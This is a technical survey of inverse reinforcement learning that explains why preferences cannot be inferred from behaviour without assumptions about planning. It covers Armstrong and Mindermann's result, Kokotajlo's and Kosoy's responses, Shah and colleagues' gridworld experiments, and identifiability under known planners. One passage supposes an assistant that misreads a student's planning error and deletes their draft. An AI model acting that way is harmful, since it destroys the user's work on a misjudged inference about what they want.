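Some people therefore proposed that planner and reward should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly all the complexity into one part. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a mixture of degenerate pairs can still meet this requirement. Under any simple rule that divides the states into two groups, Nadia could ignore her rewards in the first group and act greedily on R_π in the second. Moving the dividing line then moves complexity from planner to reward in whatever proportion the proposal demands. They admit that this may not be the simplest pair that qualifies, but they see no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler. A shorter reply is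 that a pair and its negative are balanced in the same way, so no rule about balance can choose between them.

Armstrong grants that two bits of information would be enough to ban the three degenerate pairs explicitly, but slightly less degenerate pairs would then take their place. He expects that anyone who kept banning pairs would end up specifying the right one by hand.

### Kokotajlo's reply

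Daniel Kokotajlo replied on LessWrong, a discussion site, in 2019 that the argument proves too much. Physicists also explain what they observe by splitting it in two, into laws L and initial conditions C that together produce the whole sequence of events E, so L(C) = E. In one degenerate version of this split, C is an empty void and L is the single law that E happens. In another, C is E itself and L does nothing. Both are barely longer than the shortest description of E. The real laws are complicated, they contain more information than the events do, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing. If reasons like these show that Occam's razor fails for preferences, they should also show that it fails for physics, and few philosophers of science would accept that.

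Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict, which corresponds to learning Nadia's policy, and nobody disputes that the razor helps with that. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have nothing left to do, but an observer who knew Nadia's policy perfectly would still have to decide what she wants. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, for example if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. The law that E happens regardless implies that posting them would have made no difference. Kokotajlo is correct that physicists therefore need the right split too.

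Another commenter gave what seems the best reason to treat the two cases differently. A law of physics maps one state of the world to the next, so a single history shows the same law working on a huge number of different inputs. A planner maps an entire reward function to an entire policy. Nadia has one reward function and one policy, so an observer sees her planner work only once. To learn how her planner works the way physicists learn laws, the observer would have to see what she would do with other reward functions.

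Kokotajlo's other objection doesn't depend on physics and is harder to answer. He asks us to consider what he calls the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. If this is true, the shortest program for Nadia's policy works by applying her real planner to her real reward. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so it contains that program plus a wrapper. This makes it slightly more complex than the intended pair, so the razor correctly picks the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems don't contradict this, because they show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity but don't establish which pair is simplest.

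Armstrong defended the conjecture with an analogy. Suppose one compressed file unpacks into a picture, and a second file unpacks into the same picture plus another that is large and detailed. If the two pictures are at least partly independent, the second file has to be bigger. Here the first picture is the policy, and the second picture is the table of how badly Nadia errs in each state. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute, since the table would add little length if the shortest program for the policy already uses her real planner. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to compute the errors from the policy. But he said the claim needed support, and he took the fact that nobody had found such a method as evidence against it.

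Kokotajlo has the stronger argument on this point, at least as far as the published paper goes. Nobody has found a short way to get from behaviour to biases, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody has found the shortest program for a human policy either. The hypothesis looks doubtful for other reasons, though, and Kokotajlo doesn't believe it himself. He expects better theories of the brain to explain behaviour with many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to argue about which components an assistant should serve and which it should improve on, and he thinks simplicity might not settle that. Another participant in the discussion said they would be astonished if a reward in people's heads actually drove what they do.

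The two also disagreed about how to interpret near-ties in complexity. Armstrong held that Occam's razor cannot separate a pair from its negative because their complexities are comparable. Kokotajlo thought that a search for simple theories would never settle on a theory with a pointless twist, because it would find the plain version first. If theories are weighted by simplicity and the intended pair is the simplest, a twist that adds ten bits makes the twisted version about a thousand times less likely than the plain one, while a twist that adds one bit makes it half as likely. Kokotajlo's argument therefore needs the difference in complexity to be fairly large, while Armstrong and Mindermann's needs it to be small.

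Kokotajlo also gave an example in which simplicity does seem to reveal a motive. Someone gives little to charity, makes sure that others notice, and never checks whether the money does any good. This person may care about the poor and have three separate failings, or may just want a reputation for caring. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would believe it for that reason. This is a convincing description of everyday judgement, but both explanations depend on the assumption that the person is reasonably good at getting what they want. People who judge this way don't consider that the person might hate being admired and keep attracting admiration by accident.

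### Defining a goal by how well behaviour serves it

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, has tried to build that assumption into the definition of a goal. She starts from the fact that every policy is optimal for some reward, since R_π always qualifies, so being optimal for something can't be what makes behaviour goal-directed. Her proposal is that a goal should be much easier to state than to achieve. Let U be a utility function (a discounted total of rewards) and ζ a set of beliefs about the environment. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that every policy π′ that serves U at least as well as π does satisfies

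$$C(\pi') \;\ge\; C(U) + D(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + g.$$

C is a measure of complexity that increases with a program's length and with the computing time and memory it uses. The D term penalizes beliefs far from a starting set ζ₀, which favours simple environments. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well and quickly is either long or took a lot of computation to produce.

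None of the degenerate explanations scores well on this definition. The reward R_π is about as complex as the policy it came from, so g is close to zero. If the reward is zero everywhere, a policy of doing nothing does equally well and takes only a very short program. If Nadia is supposed to be minimising her reward, nearly any short program would earn at least as much of it as she does. The definition does break the symmetry between a reward and its negative, by requiring the policy to be good at achieving U. This assumes competence, so a person who wanted something but was hopeless at getting it would not, by this definition, have it as a goal.

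In later work with Alexander Appel, Kosoy measures an agent's competence by how rarely a random policy matches it. The score is minus the logarithm of the fraction of policies, drawn at random from some baseline distribution, that do at least as well as the agent by a given standard. If only one policy in a thousand does, the agent scores about ten bits. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a hypothetical protocol, built on the same framework, that would learn a user's values and act on them.

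A small example shows what a score like this can and cannot establish. Over four working weeks, Nadia goes to bed at eleven on sixteen nights and watches another episode on the four Fridays. The baseline is a coin toss every night.

- Only about 0.6 per cent of coin-tossers would have sixteen or more early nights, so "early nights" as a goal scores 7.4 bits.
- Nearly all of them would have at least four late nights, so "late nights" scores almost nothing.
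- Only one sequence of tosses in 2²⁰ matches her on every night, so "early nights except on Fridays" scores 20 bits.

The score is decisive about the sign. If an observer also subtracts the length of each goal's description, to keep contrived goals out, they will conclude that the Friday episode is a treat unless the words "except on Fridays" take more than 12.6 bits. It may be a treat, but it may also be a lapse that happens every week because she is tired by then and forgets about Saturday morning. If the four late nights had fallen at random, listing them would have taken about 12 bits and cancelled nearly all of the advantage. An observer using this score is therefore most likely to mistake an error for a preference when the error is regular, and regular errors are what made the problem hard to begin with.

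*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes a related approach without Kolmogorov complexity. It adapts a standard IRL method to test how well behaviour can be predicted by assuming that the agent optimises a given utility function. The better the prediction, the more the behaviour is rated as directed at that function. The paper includes algorithms for computing this rating. But the assumption would poorly predict the behaviour of a person who pursued something with frequent systematic mistakes, so a low rating could mean either that they don't want it or that they plan poorly.

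Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to find goals in a system's behaviour and internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Armstrong had told Kokotajlo something similar about planners and rewards. He regards the split between them as a version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a way of treating an agent that we adopt because it is useful, and not as a natural fact about the world.

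Kosoy was more hopeful. She conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent agent has a well-defined utility function, meaning that any two candidates that explain its intelligence equally well would recommend nearly the same behaviour. She presented this as directly opposed to Armstrong's thesis, though she later wrote that her formal statement was probably false and that a different version might work. A critic pointed out that even a true version would not identify U. Kosoy replied that the aim is to act well by U, which does not require identifying it. If a person's policy is the best available with their limited computing power, a machine with more could look for the policy the person would have reached with that much power. For Nadia, this means assuming that she already does as well as her limited time and attention allow.

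## Assuming only that people plan consistently and fairly well

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues look for a weaker assumption than Kosoy's. They accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, repeating its short proof, and test how little an observer must assume for a neural network to learn a person's planner and rewards from data.

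They wanted to learn the planner because assuming the wrong one can do harm. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, a mistake psychologists call the planning fallacy. A system that attributed this behaviour to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

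### What the observer has to assume

Shah and colleagues let the observer watch a person plan for many tasks with different rewards, instead of only one. Their first assumption is that the person plans the same way in all sufficiently similar environments.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah illustrated the idea with someone who wears a seat belt but eats cake. An observer who assumes perfect planning can always explain this with a more detailed reward function, in which the person minds dying in a crash but doesn't mind dying of whatever cake causes. If the person plans the same way in both cases, another explanation is that they want a long life but give too little weight to distant consequences. Filan objected that people can care about a long life and still eat some cake. That is true, and assuming that someone plans consistently doesn't determine how much cake is a mistake.

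The assumption is also hard to state exactly. A planner could contain a separate instruction for every environment and still count as a single planner. Shah told Filan that he couldn't define the assumption formally, and that it amounts to a preference for simple planners. In the code, it meant using one neural network for all the tasks, with a small penalty on large weights. The paper calls the assumption strong because people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

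The assumption that a person plans the same way on every task is strong, but it still permits the sign flip, because someone who minimises −r on every task plans just as consistently as someone who maximises r. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's rewards for some of the tasks. In the second case, the observer can check whether the person does well or badly by those known rewards, which determines the sign for the other tasks, provided the person plans the same way there.

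Filan suggested that experimenters could create tasks with known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one, however the person values money. This still assumes that the person prefers winning to losing, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

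### The two algorithms

Both algorithms need a planner that can change gradually. The usual way to find the best policy in a small environment is *value iteration*, which repeatedly updates the value of each state using the rewards and the values of the states it can lead to. A *value iteration network* is a neural network whose layers imitate these updates. Its weights can change, so it can also learn to make consistent planning errors. It takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a probability for each action in each state.

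Gradient descent, which reduces an error through many small adjustments, can then adjust either the planner or the rewards, with the other held fixed, until the predictions match the person's behaviour.

Algorithm 1 requires known rewards for some tasks:

1. Train the network on those tasks, so that it picks up the person's biases.
2. Freeze the network, and adjust the rewards on the remaining tasks until it reproduces the person's behaviour there.

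Algorithm 2 requires no known rewards and relies on the person being close to optimal:

1. Generate random maps and rewards, compute the optimal policies, and train the network to imitate them. This step uses no data from the person.
2. Keep this network fixed and find the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour.
3. Starting from this planner and these rewards, adjust both together to improve the fit.

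In Algorithm 2, the "close to optimal" assumption only determines where the search begins. To get from there to the reversed explanation, gradient descent would presumably have to pass through planners that respond only weakly to the reward. Those planners would predict the behaviour badly, and gradient descent tends to avoid steps that make the fit worse.

Filan pointed out that the strength of this assumption depends on incidental settings, such as step size and training length. A penalty on distance from the optimal planner would be more usual. Shah agreed that a penalty would probably be easier to control, and said that starting from the optimal planner was just the first approach he had tried.

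### Results in simulated gridworlds

Shah and colleagues used simulated people, whose true rewards they knew. Each one moved around a 14-by-14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried positive or negative rewards. A move sometimes slipped sideways. One of these demonstrators planned optimally, and the other five each had a bias:

- A naive discounter overvalued immediate rewards without expecting to, and so could stop at a small reward on the way to a large one.
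- A sophisticated discounter foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it.
- A myopic planner looked only a few steps ahead and could miss the largest reward entirely.
- An overconfident planner underestimated the risk of slipping.
- An underconfident planner overestimated that risk and made needless detours.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that sampled its actions from a Boltzmann distribution, making twelve in all. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. Algorithm 1 was given the rewards for 7,000 of these and had to infer the other 1,000. The results are averages over 10 runs with different random seeds.

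Shah and colleagues scored each method by computing the best policy for its inferred rewards and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward that policy collected. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then kept it fixed while inferring rewards. They also tried an exact planner in place of the network.

| Method | Average reward, all 12 demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
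|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Algorithm 2 ("Joint w/ init") | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start ("Joint w/o init") | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner ("VI") | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions, but little of the gain came from correcting biases. Across the five biased demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality scored 86.4 per cent, Algorithm 1 86.5 and Algorithm 2 86.6. Assuming optimality did badly only when there was noise, scoring 8.5 per cent for the noisy demonstrator with no other bias. Across the five biased, noisy demonstrators, assuming Boltzmann noise scored 83.6 per cent and Algorithm 2 84.7. Algorithm 2's main advantage was therefore that nobody had to know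 in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy.

The design of the task probably explains this. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A biased demonstrator who eventually reaches that square reveals where it is, even if the route was foolish. The test would have been harder if the bias had changed the demonstrator's destination more often.

Knowing some rewards made a large difference for the two noisy discounters. Algorithm 1 collected 98.5 and 98.8 per cent for them, while Algorithm 2 collected 75.8 and 77.0. This is the paper's best evidence that a network can learn a systematic bias and correct for it. But Algorithm 1 did worse than Algorithm 2 for the overconfident demonstrator, collecting 82.1 per cent compared with 86.7. Shah had expected known rewards to help much more.

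Using a neural network as the planner was also costly. For optimal demonstrators, the exact planner collected 98.1 per cent, about ten points more than either learning algorithm. (The paper's text gives 86.2 per cent for Algorithm 2 here, but its results table lists that figure under "Coord w/ init", a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn. Algorithm 2 trains them jointly, and the "Joint w/ init" column gives 88.5.)

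Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. They are right about the five demonstrators without noise. The exact planner beat both learning algorithms on all of them, even though it wrongly treated the biased ones as optimal. But it collected only 8.7 per cent for the noisy demonstrator with no other bias, and its average over all twelve demonstrators was lower than that of either learning algorithm. The table has no results for an exact planner designed to assume noise, which Shah thought would do better than the network that assumed noise.

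### The best predictor inferred the worst rewards

Without the optimal start, Algorithm 2 collected 2.6 per cent of the possible reward. Shah described the inferred rewards as basically arbitrary, and an arbitrary reward scores about zero on average in these grids. The score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, so the rewards seem to have had little to do with anyone's behaviour. The impossibility result was a problem in practice too, although the algorithm did not infer exactly reversed preferences. Those would have scored far below zero, because the resulting policy would have headed for the worst squares.

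Yet the version without the optimal start predicted behaviour better than any other. Shah and colleagues moved the walls but left the rewards in place, then used each inferred planner and reward to predict what the demonstrator would do. This version was right 72.4 per cent of the time for optimal demonstrators, and it was also the most accurate for each of the other eleven kinds of demonstrator. The exact planner, which had inferred the best rewards for optimal demonstrators, was right only 25.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing among five actions. Several actions are often equally good, so a prediction can be wrong even when the inferred goal is right.

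Christiano had argued that predictive accuracy cannot identify the right model of a person's errors. In this experiment it was misleading, because anyone who chose a method by its accuracy on optimal demonstrators would have picked the one with nearly worthless rewards and rejected the one with the best rewards.

This is a serious difficulty for studies of real people, because nobody can look up their true rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people in a simulated road-crossing task and 47 in a driving game. Their model contains several planners that share one reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps. A network learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. The model assumes competence by training every planner to seek reward, however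 few steps ahead it looks.

On unseen episodes, the new model was 64.7 per cent accurate for crossing the road and 71.8 per cent for driving, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The two methods inferred consistent rewards, so the improvement seems to come from a better account of how people plan. Such an account is useful for predicting behaviour, and it is plausible that foresight varies with the situation. But Shah and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat the gain in accuracy as evidence that the inferred rewards are the participants' own.

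### People who are still learning

Some errors go away with experience. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, assumes that the person improves over time rather than planning well from the start. The observer sees what the person chooses but not the rewards they receive, and makes a new guess about the reward function at every step.

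Earlier methods assumed more about how the person learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that each update moves the policy in the direction that increases reward fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) requires a small learning rate known to the observer. Watching someone change does not by itself remove the sign problem, because a person with reward r who is improving makes the same changes as a person with reward −r who is getting worse. These methods assume that changes are improvements instead of assuming that the person is competent.

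Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider a learner with no regret, without specifying how the learning works. For a single choice that the person makes T times, this means that

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a_t) \le f(T),$$

where a_t is the person's choice at step t, and f(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average loss shrinks towards zero.

A simple method can find this learner's best action. At each step, the observer guesses a reward of 1 for whatever the person did last time and 0 for everything else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 + f(T). With several states, the observer remembers the last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

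The guessed reward has the same form as R_π, the degenerate reward for doing whatever the policy does. An observer who acts on it copies the person one step late, and is therefore guaranteed only to do about as well as the person.

A short proof shows that the sizes of such a learner's rewards cannot be recovered. Suppose Nadia takes cake every day from the start. She may value cake at 1 and salad at 0, or she may value both at one half. She has no regret in either case. The distance between these two reward functions is about 0.71, so any guess is at least 0.35 away from one of them. In the worst case, the total error grows in proportion to the number of days. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this argument to show that no method can reliably infer how likely a Boltzmann-rational person with Nadia's rewards would be to choose each option, either.

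Their other learner is Boltzmann-rational with respect to R̂, her current estimate of her own rewards. She chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(βR̂(a)), where β measures how reliably she picks what seems better. Her estimates get closer to the truth over time. The observer can count her choices, take logarithms as with Nadia's evenings, and divide by β.

The error in this estimate comes from chance variation in the counts and from Nadia's early misjudgements. If her total misjudgement grows like √T, the total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error approaches zero. The bound applies only once she has tried every action, and it is weak if she rarely takes one of them.

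Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, bounds for the Boltzmann learner on two other measures, one concerning the best action and the other the choice probabilities. For a single repeated choice, knowing every reward accurately already identifies a nearly best action. The conjectured bound for the best action would add a guarantee that holds no matter how rarely the person takes some actions.

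The first model treats shrinking average loss as competence. The second requires the learner to choose what seems better more often than what seems worse, so β cannot be negative, and it also requires her estimates to become correct. Her choices may stay noisy forever, but in both models misjudgements have to fade, so these results suit inexperience much better than lasting bias. Nadia has told herself every night for years that she won't be tired tomorrow, so she fits neither model. An observer who assumed that she fit one of them would conclude that she prefers the episode.

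### Several people with the same reward

Other researchers compare several people who have the same reward function but differ in how well they serve it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, consider experts who compare pairs of behaviours, and allow for some who consistently give the wrong answer. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two behaviours, the model gives the probability that expert k prefers the first as

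$$P_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

α_k measures how far to trust expert k. It is positive for a reliable expert, close to zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one whose answers the method should reverse. Reversing the signs of the reward and every α_k leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the sign ambiguity appears here too. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if the experts' comparisons overlap enough and the size of the largest α_k is fixed, the only other ambiguity in the reward is an added constant.

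The method determines the sign of the reward by assuming that reliable experts outnumber those who act against their own preferences. Training starts with a reward of zero and gives every expert equal weight, so the majority determines the direction of the first adjustments. In synthetic experiments with a reliable majority, the method found the correct sign about 99 per cent of the time.

Taking the majority answer is a sensible safeguard against a few people who misunderstand the question or answer maliciously, but it doesn't correct mistakes that most people make. If most people forget about the next morning when they choose to watch another episode, the few who remember it will look unreliable.

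Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards without modelling choice probabilities. They require an upper limit, ε, on how far each person's policy falls short of the best policy under the true reward, and they keep every reward function under which everyone stays within their limit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already shown that the behaviour of imperfect people can narrow the set of possible rewards, but it also required an optimal demonstrator.

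Nadia's lunches show how the limit works. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues use rewards that are never negative and add up to 1. If she always takes cake and loses at most ε per lunch, then

$$r_{\text{salad}} - r_{\text{cake}} \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{\text{cake}} \ge \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}.$$

When ε is 1, this rules out nothing, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's result again. When ε is 0, Nadia is optimal, as in ordinary IRL, and cake must be worth at least as much as salad. When ε is 0.1, cake must be worth at least 0.45. If a colleague with the same tastes and the same limit always takes salad, cake can be worth at most 0.55. The two of them must therefore be nearly indifferent between the dishes, which we couldn't infer from either person's lunches alone.

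Adding another person can remove candidate rewards but never restore them. The paper gives two conditions under which the remaining candidates are good enough, meaning that the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under all of them. The first is that some mixture of the people's behaviour is close to optimal and their limits are small. The second doesn't require anyone to be close to optimal, but each seriously wrong reward must be ruled out by at least one person. To rule one out, a person must be close to their limit under some correct reward, so that switching from that reward to the wrong one would put them over the limit.

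Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested the second idea on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the inferred reward. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. For a standard method based on Boltzmann-like choice, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including mistakes that many of them make.

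They then trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using demonstrations from up to five people or systems that could each use only one of five tools correctly. The model scored the optimal answer above a nearly correct one 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with five. The standard method averaged 32.3 per cent, which is worse than chance.

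The limits do not pick out a single reward. A constant reward always satisfies them, because every policy does equally well under it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore add a second assumption about competence, that the demonstrators do much better than a baseline policy. Among the rewards that satisfy the limits, they choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over that baseline.

The limits are the harder assumption to justify. If Nadia really values cake at 0.2 and salad at 0.8, she loses 0.6 at every lunch by choosing cake, and a limit of 0.1 permanently rules out her true reward. To set the limit correctly, the observer must already know something about how much she loses through her mistakes, measured by the reward the observer is trying to find.

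Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This is practical for arithmetic, where someone can check the answers, but for Nadia's evenings someone would first have to decide whether going to bed or watching the episode counts as good performance.

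## What can be recovered when the planner is known

Most of the theory of reward identifiability assumes that the observer knows exactly how the person plans, including how noisy their choices are. Armstrong and Mindermann said that an observer could never learn this from behaviour. When the planner p is known, the only unknown in the equation p(R) = π is the reward function R. The equation can still have many solutions, because a planner may turn several different reward functions into the same policy π.

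### When ambiguity does harm

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines ambiguity for any kind of evidence. It treats a source of data as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the data that a person with that reward function would produce. The data might be a policy, or the probability that the person prefers one piece of behaviour to another. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Unlimited data lets an observer identify the group of equivalent reward functions that includes the person's, but not which member of the group is the person's.

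Whether that matters depends on what the observer wants to calculate. Let g be the function that turns a reward function into the thing wanted, such as the best policy for an assistant. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

The condition requires that rewards the data cannot distinguish also lead to the same result in use. The known planner is part of f. If an observer allowed every planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, the data could not distinguish between any reward functions, and the condition would fail for any use that depends on the reward.

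Anything calculated from the data is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the data itself. If a complete policy does not determine some property of the reward, no algorithm that uses only the policy can determine it. An ambiguity result for a given planner therefore applies to every IRL method that assumes that planner.

### Two changes that behaviour does not reveal

Suppose Nadia can walk from her flat to a café and back. The walk there gives her a reward of 1, the walk back gives 0, and her discount rate is 0.9. *Potential shaping* starts by assigning a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. It then changes the reward for each transition from s to s′ to

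$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let the potential be 0 at the flat and 10 at the café. The walk there is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 10, and the walk back is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The round trip is worth 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = 1, as before. The potential adds 9 on the way out and subtracts 10 one step later, and these changes cancel because Nadia's discount factor of 0.9 makes the later 10 worth 9.

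She might also stay at the café. If each step there originally gave her 0, it now gives 0 + 9 − 10 = −1, and staying for ever is worth −10 instead of 0. Every option she has at the café is worth exactly 10 less than before, so the differences between them stay the same, and so do her choices. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. An observer who knows exactly how Nadia plans therefore cannot tell whether she mildly enjoys the walk there or loves it and hates coming home.

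The other change requires randomness in the environment. Skalse and colleagues let the reward for a transition depend on the state it leads to, and observe that only the average reward over the possible next states affects behaviour. Changing the individual rewards while keeping that average is called *successor redistribution*. Suppose that when Nadia watches another episode, she wakes rested with probability 0.2 and tired with probability 0.8. Her reward could be 2 in either case, 10 if rested and 0 if tired, or 0 if rested and 2.5 if tired. The average is 2 each time, since 0.2 × 10 = 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. She can choose whether to watch but not how she wakes, so all three rewards lead to the same choices. Rewards for transitions that can never happen can take any value without affecting behaviour.

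This second ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the current state and action, as many papers assume. That assumption is a modeling choice that hides the ambiguity without giving the observer new evidence.

### What a policy determines

If a person plans optimally, the observer learns which actions are best in each state and almost nothing about how much better they are. Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy that uses every optimal action determines the reward up to what they call *optimality-preserving transformations*. To construct one, assign any value Ψ(s) to every state. Then choose new rewards so that

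$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. The optimal actions must just reach the new value of their state, while the rest may fall short by any amount.

On the sofa, going to bed is worth 4.5 to Nadia, and watching is worth the reward for watching plus 0.9 for the chance of waking rested. Suppose the observer knows everything except the reward for watching. If Nadia plans optimally and always goes to bed, the observer can infer only that this reward is below 3.6, so it could be 2 or −1,000.

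Noise in the planner's choices narrows the set of possible rewards. If Nadia is Boltzmann-rational with a noise parameter of 1 and goes to bed five nights in six, her odds of going to bed are 5 to 1. The two values therefore differ by the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, so the reward for watching is 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution.

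The same result holds for *maximum-entropy* policies, which come from a slightly different planner. A Boltzmann-rational agent calculates the value of each action as if it would act perfectly from then on, then chooses noisily. A maximum-entropy agent gets a bonus for varying its actions and takes its own future variation into account. The two can behave differently given the same rewards, but they leave an observer with the same ambiguity about what those rewards are.

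Cao and colleagues had already found the complete set of candidates for maximum-entropy agents whose rewards depend on the state and action. For any function v that gives a number to each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and makes v the value of each state:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

Here λ measures the noise and equals 1 divided by the noise parameter. The last two terms are potential shaping with the signs reversed. The policy leaves this much freedom in the reward function because it contains fewer independent numbers. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward function consists of 50 numbers, but the policy supplies only 40, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 10 numbers are the values of the states.

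The first of the three degenerate explanations of Nadia's behaviour is that she wants nothing. By this formula, a maximum-entropy agent with a reward of zero would take every action equally often, so any other pattern rules that explanation out. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) makes this point against the common remark that a constant reward explains any behaviour. Knowing the planner also directly rules out another of the explanations, that Nadia minimises her reward.

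The third explanation remains possible, because setting v to zero everywhere leaves R = λ log π, a reward that is higher for the actions Nadia takes more often. This is a smooth version of R_π, and it makes her completely short-sighted, since only the immediate reward of each action affects her choices. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly assume such an agent.

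In all these results, the observer knows the person's whole policy. Someone who only watches the person sees just the states they visit, which is less information than Armstrong and Mindermann assumed. A Boltzmann-rational person eventually tries every action, so watching for long enough covers every state they can reach. But an optimal person may never visit most states, and the rewards in those states could be almost anything, as long as they would not have made the person go there.

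### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

An observer can also learn about a person's reward function by showing them two examples of behaviour and asking which is better. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and its *return* is its total discounted reward. Skalse and colleagues first suppose that the person always picks the trajectory with the higher return. The observer then learns how the trajectories rank but not how far apart their returns are, because the person makes the same choice whether the gap is 0.01 or 100.

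Suppose instead that the judge makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann model, with the same formula as Hosseini and colleagues but a single noise parameter, β, in place of each expert's α_k. When β is 1, the judge chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time if the gap is 0.01, 73 per cent if it is 1, and 99.3 per cent if it is 5. Because the rate of mistakes depends on the gap, we can infer the size of the gap from the choices of a judge who sometimes errs, but not from those of one who never does.

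How accurately we can measure someone's preferences depends on how accurately we model their mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, where a higher β means fewer mistakes, if someone chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, the difference in reward is 1 if β is 1, but 0.5 if β is 2. The theorem also assumes that β is positive, which rules out the possibility that the person prefers B and tends to choose the worse option.

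The form of the noise matters as well as its amount. Suppose the judge picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and C over B 99 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the difference in value between C and B is 4.6 times the difference between A and B, whatever β is. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution, it is 3.8 times as large. If the judge presses the wrong button 27 per cent of the time, we can infer from the first figure that A is better than B, but not by how much.

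This result also depends heavily on unlimited data. When β is 1, the judge picks the worse option about 34 times in 100,000 if the gap is 8 and about 5 times in 100,000 if it is 10. Telling the two gaps apart would take many thousands of repetitions of the same question.

How much can be recovered also depends on what the judge compares. Skalse and colleagues distinguish complete trajectories, which begin in a starting state and go on for ever, from *fragments*, which may be as short as a single step or empty. Nadia's two reward functions for the café give every complete trajectory from her flat the same return, so comparing such trajectories cannot separate them, but comparing fragments can. If β is 1 and she compares the walk there with doing nothing, she prefers the walk 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, and 99.995 per cent of the time when it is worth 10.

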